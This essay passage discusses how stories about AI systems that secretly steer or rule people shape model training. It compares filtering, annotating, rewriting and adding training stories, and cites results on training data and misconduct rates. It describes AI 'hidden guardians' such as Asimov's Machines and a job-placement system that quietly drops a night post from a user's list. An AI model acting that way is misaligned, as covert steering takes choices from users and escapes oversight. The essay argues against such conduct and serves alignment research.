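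OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which the revision arranges its guidance, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz quotes a passage that warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out something the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. It may therefore say that the night post looks stressful, but it must leave the post on the list.

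According to Mowshowitz, under the revised Spec the model should also adapt to what it knows about the user, silently where possible, without overriding the details of a request. A model could follow this by putting the calmer jobs first. If the user asks only for "a few jobs that might suit me", the model has to choose which ones to list, and it is hard to say when a tactful choice becomes a hidden one. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples several reasons all support the same answer, so the examples give little guidance on difficult cases.

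OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, which models should not pursue autonomously. Asimov's Machines would have broken this rule. OpenAI bases it on respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom, since a model that obeyed only the instructions it thought good for society would make OpenAI a judge of morality on a very broad scale. The rule restrains the model, but by Philip Pettit's standard it leaves a good deal of power with the company that writes the rules.

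Anthropic relies more on character. *Claude's constitution* generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules, and keeps firm rules mainly for cases where errors would be severe, judgment may be unreliable, or flexibility would invite manipulation. It also asks Claude not to influence people by bypassing their reason, and treats influence Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. This is close to the publicity principle, applied to one conversation at a time. Claude needs a check like this because a hidden guardian would also claim to act from care and good judgment.

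### Keeping, filtering, annotating, rewriting or adding stories

A developer who wants models to follow such rules has several options for stories about secret machines. One is to keep the stories unchanged, which takes no work and is reasonable in pretraining, where any one novel has little effect. A model trained on the stories and the debates about them can also discuss hidden AI rule intelligently with a user. Keeping them unchanged is most likely to fail in a small fine-tuning set.

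Filtering removes bad examples without anyone having to write good ones. Tice and colleagues' filter helped, though it removed a good deal of text. It seems to have been unnecessary once they added documents about well-behaved AIs, since a model trained with both measures did about as well as one trained with the added documents alone.

Filtering stories about tyrannical AIs out of the training data would also remove some of the best arguments against hidden rule. Dolores explains to Caleb how a forecast can bring about the failure it predicts, and Natalie Philips protests that the Daemon answers to no one. A filter that searched for killings and threats would delete both scenes and might well leave "The Evitable Conflict", in which the cleverest character thinks secret government may be wonderful. The model would then be trained on much more of the case for hidden guardians than of the case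 against them.

A defender of filtering could reply, with some force, that Mill, Pettit and Sparrow make the arguments more carefully than the stories do, and without including instructions for a coup. But Caleb, unlike Pettit's slave, doesn't know he has a master, and fiction is unusually good at showing what it is like to live under a power without knowing it exists. A filter as broad as Tice and colleagues' might also remove Sparrow's article, because the article uses common AI terms.

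Commentary keeps the story and adds an explanation of what the machine did wrong. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that models learn more from reasons than from bare examples, so a note explaining that Incite could have shown Caleb his forecast and offered him help would be better than "Rehoboam is evil." The note should appear next to the scene it discusses, though Enkhbayar's experiment with insecure code suggests that even this may not be enough. Writing thousands of good notes is also expensive. The likely failure is a model that has learned to write excellent notes and still drops the job, as in the invented table. Kutasov and colleagues mention a similar danger with Anthropic's constitution, which a model might learn to recite without internalizing it.

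A developer could go further and rewrite the stories. If models learn most from characters who resemble the Assistant, the developer could make the hidden guardian colder and give its warmth to a character who tells people the truth. But the model would then learn a false version of a real work, and may tell a user that Susan Calvin objected to the Machines. Changing only the narration could also fail, because the machine would still be steering people in secret. The best evidence for rewriting comes from a different kind of text. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude revise an AI's answers to people with ethical problems to fit the constitution better. Training on the revised answers left a misconduct rate of about 1%, compared with 19% without the revision.

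Adding new stories has the most evidence behind it. Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs worked far better than the filter, and they kept most of their benefit when the researchers used them only in the last tenth of the base model's training. Average scores on seven standard tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. Someone also has to write the stories, which need to vary a great deal.

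In a story of this kind, the placement system would show Marta Lind its 70% forecast and ask whether she wanted it to keep her away from night work. She would refuse, and it would send her application to St Anne's. In some of the stories she should do well there, and in others she should start drinking again, with the system still treating the decision as hers. If every refusal turned out well, a model might learn to respect refusals only when it expected no harm, as a hidden guardian does.

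Such stories could fail by teaching a model to ask for consent without giving users real control. The model might ask permission for trivial things, or ask about important ones and then keep pressing a user who has said no. The test should therefore include users who refuse, and record what the model does afterwards.

A small set of conversations could supplement the stories. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' most effective training sets, the user faces the ethical problem and the AI gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the model as much as training on 28 times as many tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. A developer could add conversations in which a manager asks whether to hide a night post from an employee who has stopped drinking, and the AI explains why the manager should talk to her first.

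On present evidence, a developer has good reason to keep stories about AI tyrants in the pretraining data and to add stories of disclosure and refusal late in training. It would be sensible to leave admiring stories about hidden guardians out of a small fine-tuning set until someone has run the test. A developer who needs them anyway, perhaps for a model that helps novelists, should check the finished model with the job list and a user who has mentioned a breakdown.
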